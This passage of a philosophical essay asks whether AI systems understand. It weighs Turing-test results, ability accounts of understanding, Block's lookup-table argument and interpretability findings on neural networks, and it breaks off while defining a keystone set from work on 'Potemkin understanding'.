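Jefferson wanted a machine to feel what went into its sonnet and to know that it had written it. He thought a mechanism might signal grief when its valves fused but could not feel any. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, each of us could be sure only of our own thoughts. Turing doubted that Jefferson wanted to go that far, and said that people usually avoid the problem by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

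Turing then described a test that he thought Jefferson might accept, the oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learned it by rote. He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The machine says that "a spring day" would not scan and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Jefferson had dismissed artificial signals of feeling as "an easy contrivance", but Turing thought he would not say that about answers like these.

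The oral examination meets only half of Jefferson's demand. It tests whether the machine knows what it has written, but it provides little evidence of whether the machine felt anything. Turing accepted that consciousness was mysterious and thought he could answer his own question without solving the mystery. His charge of solipsism works only as long as we don't know whether the machine has feelings. If we suppose it has none, as we do with Z, Jefferson can deny that it thinks and still credit other people with thought.

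### The argument from parity

Turing's reply suggests a general argument for treating people and machines alike:

1. We believe that other people understand things because of what they say and do.
2. What a certain machine says and does displays understanding equally well.
3. If we have the same evidence for two conclusions, we should not accept one and reject the other.
4. Therefore, if we believe that other people understand things, we should believe that the machine does too.

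The weak point is the first premise, because behaviour is not our only evidence about other people. We also know that they grew up much as we did and have the same kind of brain, which each of us knows from our own case can produce understanding. Our evidence about them therefore differs from our evidence about Z.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the starting odds can matter. Suppose you think the odds are 99 to 1 that a stranger in your town understands English, and 1 to 99 that an unfamiliar machine does. Each then gives answers that would be a hundred times more likely if it understood English than if it didn't. Multiplying the odds by a hundred gives 9,900 to 1 for the stranger but only about even odds for the machine. That factor may also be smaller for the machine, because a language model that learned from human writing might produce humanlike answers without understanding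 them.

A defender of parity can reply that people recognised understanding in one another long before they knew what brains did, and that shared biology is relevant only if understanding depends on biology, which is in dispute. But a difference can reasonably affect the odds that Z understands even if we are unsure whether it matters, so the parity argument doesn't show that we should be as confident about Z as about a person. It does count against giving Z's performance no weight at all, since more good answers would keep raising the odds.

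### What happened when people played the game

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Under similar conditions, Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and then repeated the study with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes and then chose the one that seemed human.

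Some models received only background information, such as recent news, and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old who liked internet culture and used slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
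| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators cannot reliably tell it from a person. Both models passed with the persona, and GPT-4.5 did significantly better than chance in both groups, so interrogators took it for the human more often than they chose the real person. ELIZA's low score suggests that interrogators were not simply guessing. In earlier three-player tests with older language models, interrogators spotted the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa won more games overall than the roughly 30 per cent implied by Turing's prediction.

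These results are weaker evidence of understanding than one might hope. The model was instructed to adopt a persona that kept most answers under five words and didn't claim wide knowledge. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Those who judged a witness human because it didn't know something were right more often than most, so Z would have to hide much of what it can do. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and is not a direct test of intelligence. They deny that a model could win by simple tricks alone, because it had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That may be so, but seeming human in small talk doesn't require much understanding. Turing's examination on the sonnet is a better model for a test of understanding than his game.

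### The abilities involved in understanding why

Some philosophers hold that understanding is an ability, or a set of abilities, and say what someone who has it can do, which would tell an examiner which answers to look for. Alison Hills gives such an account of understanding why something is so. She says that when you grasp the relationship between a fact and the reason for it, you have that relationship "under your control" and can use it.

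Take the fact that ice floats on water. The reason is that ice is less dense, because water molecules settle into an open arrangement as they freeze and take up about nine per cent more room. Hills lists six abilities, and a system could display them in this example as follows:

1. Following someone else's explanation. If a teacher said that water expands as it freezes and that ice is therefore denser, the system would have to notice that the second step was wrong.
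2. Explaining the fact in one's own words. It could tell a child who had never heard of density that a block of ice weighs less than the water that would fill the same space.
3. Drawing the conclusion from the reason. If it learned that ice was less dense than water, it would have to work out that ice floats.
4. Drawing a similar conclusion from a similar reason. If it learned that candle wax shrinks as it sets, it would have to work out that solid wax sinks in melted wax.
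5. Giving the reason for the fact. When someone asked why ice floats, it would have to mention density and not, say, the fact that ice is cold.
6. Giving the right reason for a similar fact. If someone said that ice sinks in pure alcohol, it would have to answer that ice is denser than alcohol.

A language model that had learned from hundreds of pages about ice might manage the second and fifth tasks by repeating what they said. The fourth and sixth are harder to do by rote, especially if the examiner invents the substance. This fits the view, widely held among philosophers, that someone can memorise a correct explanation without understanding it, and that such a person lacks the ability to reason with it. Hills's account leaves open exactly how similar the other cases have to be. If a system dealt correctly with wax and alcohol but couldn't explain why a steel ship floats, it would be natural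 to say that it understood floating to some degree.

The list doesn't include experience. It also doesn't matter much on an ability account how someone acquired the abilities, so a person could come to understand by luck. Philosophers usually think knowledge is different, because whether a belief counts as knowledge depends on how the person formed it. Other philosophers think the abilities on the list are just the ones needed to know a correct explanation, but the tests for a system would be much the same if they were right.

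For Hills, a person who understands why ice floats must also believe that it floats and believe the explanation. Performance may not show whether this requirement is met, so a critic could accept that Z displays all six abilities and still deny that it has any beliefs.

### Seeing consequences without calculation

According to *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a theory in a given context if they can reason qualitatively about its consequences without exact calculation. Someone who understands why ice floats can see that a lake will freeze from the top and that a full bottle of water may burst in the freezer. A simple program could divide the density of ice by the density of water to calculate that about 92 per cent of a floating block lies below the surface, but it could not predict what would happen to the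 lake or the bottle.

De Regt's standard excludes calculation with the theory itself, so the fact that computers work by calculating doesn't prevent them from meeting it. A language model performs billions of multiplications to predict that the bottle will burst, but none of them need be a step in solving an equation about ice. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) applies the criteria de Regt developed with Dennis Dieks to AI systems, including possible machine scientists. It also describes an oracle whose predictions always come true. Scientists would find such an oracle enormously useful, but it would not satisfy them, because they would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions.

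De Regt's standard is hard to apply by judging performance alone. A machine could do the exact calculation internally and report only that the bottle will burst, giving the same answer as a physicist who saw the result at once. An evaluator would need to know how the machine reached its answer to tell whether it met the standard.

*Towards a benchmark for scientific understanding in humans and machines* (Barman, Caron, Claassen and de Regt, 2024) proposes a way to turn such accounts into tests. It treats understanding as the ability to perform certain tasks and describes questions at three levels. The first asks for information, such as the density of ice. The second asks for an explanation, such as why ice floats. The third asks how things would be different in other circumstances, such as what would happen to a lake in winter if ice were denser than water. People and machines would answer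 the same questions, so researchers could compare them. The paper outlines a benchmark but doesn't report scores for any system. Questions of the third kind are the most informative, but they become less so once they appear in textbooks, as the lake question does, because a system may have learned the answers by rote.

### From answering questions to having beliefs

The critic who says that Z has no beliefs has to deal with Cappelen and Dever's argument in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from what they regard as a simple observation. When asked for the capital of France, ChatGPT understands the question and answers that it is Paris. They then argue that some mental capacities imply others. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them.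 Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. A system that can choose actions to achieve its goals can reason. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, and they deliberately leave consciousness out of the discussion.

One can reject the links, for instance by saying that ChatGPT answers questions but knows nothing. Cappelen and Dever reply that we find out what people know from their answers, and that school tests would be pointless if right answers were not a sign of knowledge. More people will object to the starting point, that ChatGPT understands the question, since this is what is in dispute. Cappelen and Dever answer that we do not need a theory of understanding to recognise it. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask some Mandarin speakers to talk to her. If aliens landed and told us jokes in English, we would not want to dissect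 them before deciding that they spoke it.

They insist that they are arguing from evidence, and do not claim that answering questions well is all there is to understanding them. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we have strong evidence that he is the murderer, although he could conceivably be innocent. In their view, the Chinese room similarly shows only that good answers could be misleading, which we already knew. Searle's opponents can make this reply without accepting that good performance constitutes understanding.

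The argument depends on how good people are at detecting minds. Cappelen and Dever put our accuracy at well over 99 per cent, since we hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine. They add that users worldwide describe chatbots as understanding and answering them. But until recently, nearly everything that could hold a long conversation was human, so our record may show only that we are good at recognising people. Cappelen and Dever raise this worry in a footnote and accept that, if it is right, we should not expect the same accuracy with language models. They answer that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with strange bodies. This doesn't show that our attributions would be accurate, because a story's writer decides which creatures have minds.

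Widespread agreement is also weaker evidence if the people who agree share a bias. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgments about chatbots reflect a tendency to see them as human. Nora's case doesn't help much, since we know before anyone talks to her that she can understand some language. The aliens are a better comparison, but they did not learn to talk by being trained to continue our sentences. Cappelen and Dever have given a reason to take a chatbot's answers as evidence of understanding, though probably weaker evidence than a person's answers would be.

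### The claim that AI has reached human-level intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego (2026) reach a similar conclusion about intelligence. They begin with Turing's question and think the answer now looks like yes. They assume that humans have general intelligence and say that it comes in degrees. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, they argue that some artificial systems have it too, judged by reasonable standards and without bias towards humans. They criticise sceptics who respond to each new success by predicting failure at something slightly harder, which they regard as dogma rather than a scientific hypothesis.

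One published reply rejects Chen and colleagues' comparison, which treats people and language models as two black boxes and judges both by their outputs. We got the concept of intelligence from people, and we don't fully understand how their minds work, while engineers built language models and know that training optimises them to predict text. The parity argument has the same weakness. These differences are a reason to treat the evidence differently in the two cases, but they don't show that language models lack intelligence. Knowing what a process selects for doesn't tell us everything it will produce, since natural selection favours organisms that reproduce and has also produced some that can do algebra.

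In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. Benchmarks test particular capabilities under controlled conditions, and he thinks that people who rely on them mistake better and better approximations of intelligence for intelligence itself. He is right about entailment, but Chen and colleagues can reply that the results are still strong evidence. Calling something an approximation also suggests that it falls short somewhere. Further tests could reveal a shortfall that would appear outside the controlled conditions, but if it would never appear in anything the system did, Marcus would need to explain what it is.

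Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Some researchers attribute the models' success to humanlike capacities and others to shallow pattern matching. One way to make the difference concrete is to ask how a system would handle problems that differ from those it has encountered.

### Cases nobody has tried

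An ability is more than a record of successes. Suppose a girl has recited the seven times table without a mistake every day for a year, but nobody has ever asked her for seven times thirteen. Whether she can multiply by seven depends partly on what she would say if someone did. If understanding is an ability, it has to cover questions she hasn't been asked, so it can't be the same thing as a list of right answers.

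Someone who holds an ability account can accept all of this. Hills's list already covers what a person can do in similar cases, including cases that never come up. The objection is a bigger problem for anyone who defines understanding by actual performance. Z excels on every test, but people will only ever set a limited number. Z has the ability only if it would also have done well on the tests that nobody sets. Goldstein and Stanovsky's functional understanding is more plausible as a kind of understanding if their definition includes those cases.

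We can have evidence about cases nobody has tried. We know that a vase is fragile without dropping it, because we have seen similar vases break. If the girl gets seven times thirteen right, and then seven times twenty-six, it becomes less likely that she has only memorised a table. Similarly, a system is less likely to have only memorised its answers if it can say correctly whether an invented solid would float in an invented liquid. A correct answer to a new question is much better evidence of understanding than another correct answer to an old one.

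A system can also have an ability and sometimes fail to exercise it. A good swimmer with cramp may need rescuing. Cappelen and Dever warn against treating poor performance as proof that a system has no mind, since children often give irrelevant answers or make things up. But failures can show that an ability is narrower than it seemed. If a system explained perfectly why ice floats in water and then said that solid wax would float in melted wax for the same reason, we would suspect it had learned about ice but not about density.

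We would naturally explain the girl's new answers by supposing that she had learned a method of multiplication, since one method covers any number of cases. An account that considers only what a system would say doesn't require such a method. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores in advance a sensible reply to every possible conversation, and it would also answer correctly if someone asked it a question that nobody had ever asked.

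## Equal performance from different mechanisms

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a machine that is a lookup table, a stored list that pairs every possible input with an output. He starts from all the conversations that two people could type in an hour. The number of these is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. A large team goes through them and keeps the ones in which the second speaker always makes sense. To keep the answers convincing, the team might reply as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

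The machine stores these conversations on tape. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It can continue this way for an hour, whatever the interrogator asks.

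Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. A two-way radio also produces sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end, but that person has to hear the questions, whereas the programmers finished their work before the interrogator asked any.

Block's argument runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
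2. The machine has that capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. Therefore intelligence is not the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people, so a machine that lacks it presumably understands nothing either. Searle claims that manipulating symbols could never produce thought, whereas Block claims only that this way of manipulating them does not.

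Block's machine extends earlier objections to behaviourism from pain to intelligence. A good actor can pretend to be in pain, so behaving as if one is in pain is not enough for being in pain. It is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent, but Block's machine gives a perfect imitation of intelligence without having any thoughts.

Block uses the case of Jones to answer the objection that adding a condition about what happens inside changes the meaning of "intelligent". Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He moves second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. Once we learn this, we stop thinking that he is a genius, but we haven't changed what we mean by "genius".

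Block argues in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as simple. Its fault is therefore not that it borrows its answers. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (McDermott 2014) requires that the table in such arguments not come from sentient beings who act out the replies, and imagining accidental tapes helps meet this condition. Block says the machine lacks "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He admits that he can't say much more than that, but he thinks he doesn't have to, since we can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one.

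### How big the table would be

A keyboard with 100 characters can produce 100^1000, or 10^2000, different strings of 1,000 characters, the length of a conversation of about 200 words. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the next character is, on average, about as uncertain as a coin toss to someone who has read the text so far. That leaves roughly 2^1000, or 10^301, sensible strings. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could store a whole conversation, there would be room for only one in every 10^221 of these strings.

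Block knew that the table's size was a problem and estimated 10^1500 strings for an hour's test. He also suggested a way to shrink it. The table needs only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so the programmers could arrange it as a tree that branches only when the interrogator speaks. If the interrogator types half of the 1,000 characters, the tree has about 2^500, or 10^150, branches. This is far smaller than the full table, but it still has about 10^70 times as many branches as there are atoms in the observable universe.

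Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, estimates the longest conversation the largest possible lookup table could handle. He imagines dividing the part of the universe that could affect us into cubes 10^-35 metres across, the smallest scale at which he thinks anything could store information. With one bit in each cube, the table would hold fewer than 10^200 bits. It would run out after about 670 characters, which take less than a minute to say. Even if he had underestimated the storage by a factor of 10^1000, the limit would be only about 4,000 characters.

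In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), he refined the estimate by taking into account that signals from distant storage need time to arrive. His calculations give these limits:

| Storage | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, at the highest density | 37 seconds |
| The same density, near enough for replies to arrive in time | 27 seconds |
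| A sphere the size of the Earth, at the same density | 25 seconds |
| A sphere with a radius of one mile, at the same density | 23 seconds |
| A sphere with a radius of one mile, at a terabit per cubic centimetre | 6 seconds |

A larger store would allow only a slightly longer conversation, because each extra character doubles the size of the table. A universe ten times as old would add about half a second.

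### What the size does to the argument

These figures do not refute Block, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Such a claim has to hold in every conceivable case, so the machine can be a counterexample even if nobody could build it. Block did suggest that the machine might be physically possible if matter were infinitely divisible, since the tapes could then fit inside a human head. Shieber replies that physics limits the information a region can hold by its surface area, however finely matter divides. But Block can still appeal to a world with different laws of physics and the same human psychology.

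Shieber accepts that Block is right about what is conceivable, but argues that a conversation can still give us excellent evidence that a machine is not reading its answers from a table. He first infers a general capacity from a sample of answers. If you throw many darts at random at a board and three-quarters land on red, much of the board is probably red. Similarly, suppose a machine can respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible series of questions. If an interrogator picks 100 series at random, the chance that the machine will respond sensibly to more than three-quarters of them is at most about 1 in 500. With 1,000 series, it is about 1 in 10^27.

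Second, a machine that can deal with half of all possible conversations longer than a minute cannot have stored them, because by the figures above they would not fit in the universe. It must produce its answers in some more compact way. Shieber therefore thinks that passing enough tests of this length gives a kind of statistical proof, with only a tiny chance of error, that the machine has not memorised its answers.

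The calculation assumes that the interrogator picks at random from all possible questions. Real interrogators don't, and most of the games in Jones and Bergen's study consisted of small talk. A table of common remarks would go undetected for longer against someone who asked about the weather than against someone who asked whether a wax boat would float in alcohol. Shieber's argument therefore applies best to examinations with unpredictable questions.

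It also rules out only one mechanism. Block suggested that a smaller table might be enough if it also had tricks like ELIZA's, such as turning people's remarks back into questions. McDermott says that an argument about lookup tables should not rely on vaguely imagined tricks, and he seems right. A table clearly doesn't think, but it is much less clear that a collection of tricks good enough for any conversation wouldn't. Someone assessing a real system still has to consider a mixture of lookup and other methods, since the system may have memorised some answers and worked out others.

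Block also described machines that would not need an enormous table. One predicts what you would say by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. Another uses a theory of your psychology to work out your reply. He thought it arguable that neither would be thinking, but only sketched an argument. Shieber reports that Block has since said his remarks about the psychological simulator went too far. Shieber claims only to have answered the objection from memorisation, and leaves open whether another objection to the Turing test might succeed.

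### Finite memory and infinite language

Goldstein and Stanovsky argue that Z cannot be a lookup table. They reason that a language contains infinitely many meaningful texts, but Z runs on finite hardware and can memorise only a finite number of them. If Z were a lookup table, it would therefore fail on some texts outside its memory, whereas Z by definition never fails where people succeed.

Their conclusion is right about any Z that someone could build, but it does not follow from the infinity of language. A language has infinitely many texts only because there is no limit to how long a text can be. Only finitely many texts are a thousand pages or shorter, so a large enough finite table could cover them all. The texts it could not cover might be too long for people as well. As Block says of conversations, nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years, so failing one would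 not distinguish Z from a person.

One could answer that our limits are incidental. Linguists influenced by Noam Chomsky say that we have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, and that only things like boredom, poor memory and death stop us. A table lacks this capacity because it has no reply to anything beyond its last entry. Block accepts this difference. But anyone who draws it has to separate the mechanism that processes language from the things that interfere with it, and so is no longer judging by behaviour alone.

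A better reply would be that Z cannot have stored an answer to every possible ten-minute conversation, because no physical device could hold them all. This argument works for tests of limited length, which are the only tests anyone will set, but it rules out only stored answers. A pocket calculator also gives correct answers to more sums than anyone could list, because it uses one method for all of them.

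Goldstein and Stanovsky also consider whether Z might rely on spurious correlations, patterns that often accompany the right answer without being a reason for it. For instance, a pupil might pass a multiple-choice test by always picking the longest option. They argue that any such pattern must break down in some cases, and Z would fail in those cases. This rules out spurious correlations if Z passes every possible test. But a real system has passed only the tests people have given it, and the pattern may have held in all of them.

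### Networks that draw the same picture

Lookup tables and calculators are simple enough that we know how they get their answers. Trained neural networks are harder to classify, but researchers can look inside them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture and shows the network's entire behaviour on that grid. The researchers could also draw how strongly each neuron in the network responded at each position.

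Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked and having a program vary the networks that had drawn them. Kumar and colleagues rewrote these networks in a standard layered form without changing what they computed. They then used stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, to train other networks to draw the same pictures. This method repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors.

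The networks produced the same pictures but were very different inside. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up paper, describes a pair that both draw a butterfly. In the conventionally trained network, the neurons respond in lopsided patterns, broken into small pieces, that don't match the butterfly's main parts. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), neurons in Picbreeder networks often stand for recognisable features, such as the parts of a face. Changing one weight in a Picbreeder network tends to change the whole picture in a way that makes sense, whereas the same kind of change in a conventionally trained network makes the picture incoherent.

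Kumar and colleagues say that the conventionally trained networks have a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces where one would do. They compare such a network to a program in which someone has copied the same code into many files, with slight variations. A representation is entangled if things that should be independent affect one another, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background. The ideal is a unified, factored representation, with one piece for each capability and no interference between the pieces.

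These networks exist, and they resemble the hypothetical systems in Block's argument, which give the same output for every input but work differently inside. The match may not be perfect, because two networks that give the same output at every pixel could give different outputs at positions between pixels, which are also possible inputs.

Each network draws a single picture, so it would be a mistake to say that one understands butterflies and the other doesn't. Kumar and colleagues call the setting a toy domain. They do not claim that all networks trained by gradient descent are fractured, or that Picbreeder's method is better in general. They treat fracture in large language models as a hypothesis and argue that it deserves study.

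They say the difference would matter when a model learns something new or faces unfamiliar problems. Suppose a model uses one piece of its network for the arithmetic in calculus problems and another for the arithmetic in physics problems. If it learns a better way to do arithmetic in calculus, its physics won't improve. Such a fractured model might also do badly on unfamiliar problems, where it has few examples and needs to apply a principle it learned elsewhere. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* uses pairs of networks with identical outputs to study what happens when they learn something new. It concludes that networks with unified factored representations are less prone to catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of old abilities during new training.

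If that is right, the networks behave alike only until someone trains them further. Someone who thinks understanding is an ability can therefore accept that the difference matters, since building on what one has learned is an ability too. Kumar and colleagues' results give us a reason to look inside a system to find out what it would do in other circumstances, but they don't support Block's stronger claim that mechanism would matter even if it made no difference to what the system could ever do.

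### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described how the planets move, and Isaac Newton later explained their motion by a force proportional to the product of two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that had learned to predict orbits had learned anything like this law.

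Researchers trained a model on the paths of planets, and it became excellent at predicting where a planet would go next. They then tested it with what they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to extend a few examples in one way and not another. Someone who knows that a sequence consists of square numbers will continue 1, 4, 9 with 16, while someone who has noticed only that the gaps are 3 and 5 might continue it differently. The researchers trained the model a little further, this time to predict the force on a planet at each point in its path. If it had predicted orbits by using something like Newton's law, it should have learned this easily and extended the examples correctly.

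The model that predicted orbits did not predict forces correctly. The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law the model's force predictions followed. The resulting formula made no physical sense. A model can therefore predict orbits very well without being disposed to apply Newton's laws to them.

This is better evidence of a missing principle than ordinary mistakes would be, because the model's original predictions were good. But it does not show that the model had no understanding of orbits. Kepler didn't know Newton's law, yet he understood a good deal about how planets move, though not why. The probe also depends on what the further training brings out. A model might use a principle when it predicts positions but fail to apply it to a new kind of answer. Similarly, a student who can use a formula but not rearrange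 it has a limited understanding of it, but still has some.

Vafa and colleagues' method is closer to testing the model than to inspecting its internals, since it draws conclusions from what the model does after more training. Inspecting the mechanism directly can give a different kind of evidence.

### General methods inside models

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found a general method for addition in a small network. They had trained it to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, on which 100 plus 20 makes 7. At first it got the sums it had trained on right and most others wrong, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After much more training, it got nearly all the others right too. The researchers examined the network and worked out that it now represented numbers as angles and combined them by rotation, much like moving the hand of a clock.

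There are only 12,769 sums of this kind, so anyone could store them all in a table. The table and the network would then perform equally well on every possible question, and we could not distinguish them even by testing every sum. The researchers also knew which sums were absent from the network's training data, and they could examine how the network processed them.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use such findings to propose three forms of understanding that researchers could look for inside a model:

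- Conceptual understanding, in which the model has an internal feature that connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. A single feature might respond to the name of a bridge in several languages and to descriptions that don't name it.
- Understanding of the state of the world, in which the model connects features to represent facts and keeps track of changes. A model that has learned from lists of moves in a board game might keep a record of where the pieces are.
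- Principled understanding, in which the model no longer depends on a collection of memorised facts because it has found a mechanism that connects them. The clock network's rotations are an example.

These indicators partly clarify what Block meant by richness. A lookup table has none of them. It stores "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "Which city has the Eiffel Tower?" as separate entries, and nothing in the machine connects them.

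However, a general mechanism is not enough for understanding. A pocket calculator has one for addition, but few people would say it understands arithmetic. The clock network can't use its sums to tell anyone when a train will arrive. Beckmann and Queloz's indicators are more persuasive when a system has many of them and can use them together, because people who understand addition can also count, explain what a total means and notice when an answer is absurd.

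Researchers can also generalise too quickly from the mechanisms they find. Kumar and colleagues complain that people who study the insides of networks often concentrate on one neuron or a small group. They may find a mechanism for addition and miss that the model uses a different one for adding prices or dates. To show that a model understands addition in Beckmann and Queloz's third sense, researchers would have to show that it uses the same mechanism in all, or at least most, of these cases.

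Beckmann and Queloz, who do not claim that models understand things as people do, point out that a model often runs several mechanisms for the same task in parallel, some general and others closer to rules of thumb. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, which they cite, similarly found that a model uses different mechanisms within a single sum. Some parts of the model estimate the size of the answer, while others work out properties such as whether it is odd or even.

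### Which differences matter

Block's argument rules out one mechanism for intelligence without requiring any other in particular, so an intelligent system need not work as we do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Human and Martian psychologists then discover that the two species think by very different mechanisms, as if different engineers had designed them. One species might draw conclusions directly from sentences in its own language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this difference that the Martians aren't intelligent.

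Adding numbers by rotating angles seems to be a difference of the Martian kind. So does combining a rough estimate with a precise check, which people sometimes do themselves. These methods may look odd to someone who learned to add by carrying digits, but neither is a reason to deny that a system understands addition.

Fracture is more serious. Suppose a boy can work out 15 per cent of a number in a maths lesson but cannot work out a 15 per cent discount in a shop. His teacher would say that he doesn't understand percentages very well, even if most of the class had the same problem. The complaint is that he can't use in the shop what he learned in the lesson, not that his mind works differently from other people's. Correcting his mistakes in one place won't help him in the other.

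An internal difference arguably matters to understanding if it affects what a system can do with what it has learned, such as applying it to a new case, combining it with something else or correcting it everywhere at once. By this standard, it matters whether a system has memorised its sums or works them out, but not which of two equally flexible methods it uses.

Someone who agrees with Dummett may reply that mechanism then matters only because it affects performance. That may be close to the truth for systems that anyone could build, but Block's table is the exception. Even if we imagine that it also contains suitable replies to every new case and every correction, it still seems to understand nothing. If so, there is more to understanding than flexible performance, although our only example of this is a machine that no one could build.

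Block's point is harder to use against Z, which is too capable to be a lookup table. It is also hard to see how a badly fractured system could keep succeeding at every new problem. Anyone who uses the way Z works as a reason to deny that it understands would have to say what is wrong with the way it works, and "not rich enough" is too vague to settle the matter.

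## What test results can and cannot establish

Most people who want to know whether a system understands something cannot see how the system works, so they have to judge it by its results. A result is stronger evidence of understanding when the system could not easily have got it without understanding.

Suppose an examiner thinks it as likely as not that a student understands probability theory, and the student then passes an exam. To decide what to think now, the examiner needs two numbers: the probability that a student who understood the subject would pass, and the probability that one who didn't would pass. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds:

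odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass, if she understands) ÷ P(pass, if she does not)

Suppose, for illustration, that the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05 and that the odds start even. The ratio is 19, so the odds become 19 to 1, and the probability that she understands rises from 50 to 95 per cent.

A language model then passes the same exam. The examiner again starts from even odds and thinks the model would pass with a probability of 0.95 if it understood the subject. But the model may have learned from thousands of past papers, so he puts its probability of passing without understanding at 0.70. The ratio is then only about 1.36, and the probability that the model understands the subject rises to about 58 per cent. In the argument from parity, the person and the machine had different starting odds. Here they have the same starting odds and the same mark, but the pass is still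 much weaker evidence of understanding for the machine. The same caution would apply to a student who had seen the paper in advance.

Ten passes of this weaker kind would raise the probability to about 95 per cent if they were independent, because 1.36 to the power of ten is about 21. But they are unlikely to be independent. A model that passed the first exam by relying on past papers will probably pass the next nine the same way, so the later passes add little evidence.

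When two hypotheses give a result the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result favours neither. Z is the extreme case, because everyone who accepts its description expects it to get full marks, even if they think it doesn't understand. Full marks should therefore not change their confidence that Z understands, whether it was 80 per cent or 20 per cent.

With real systems, the hypotheses usually predict different results on some tests. For example, a model that relies on past papers should do badly on a question unlike any of them. Researchers can therefore look for tests that a system would be unlikely to pass without understanding.

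### Exams written for people

The construct validity of a test is the degree to which it measures the capacity its designers say it measures. A test can be valid for one kind of candidate and not for another. A ten-year-old who multiplies two six-digit numbers in her head has an unusual gift for arithmetic, but the same answer from a pocket calculator may show only that the calculator is working.

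*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a short exam can reveal so much about a person. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake.

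They make the idea precise as follows. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, including definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string in X a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it is not. One interpretation, f\*, is correct, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal subset of X that meets this condition:

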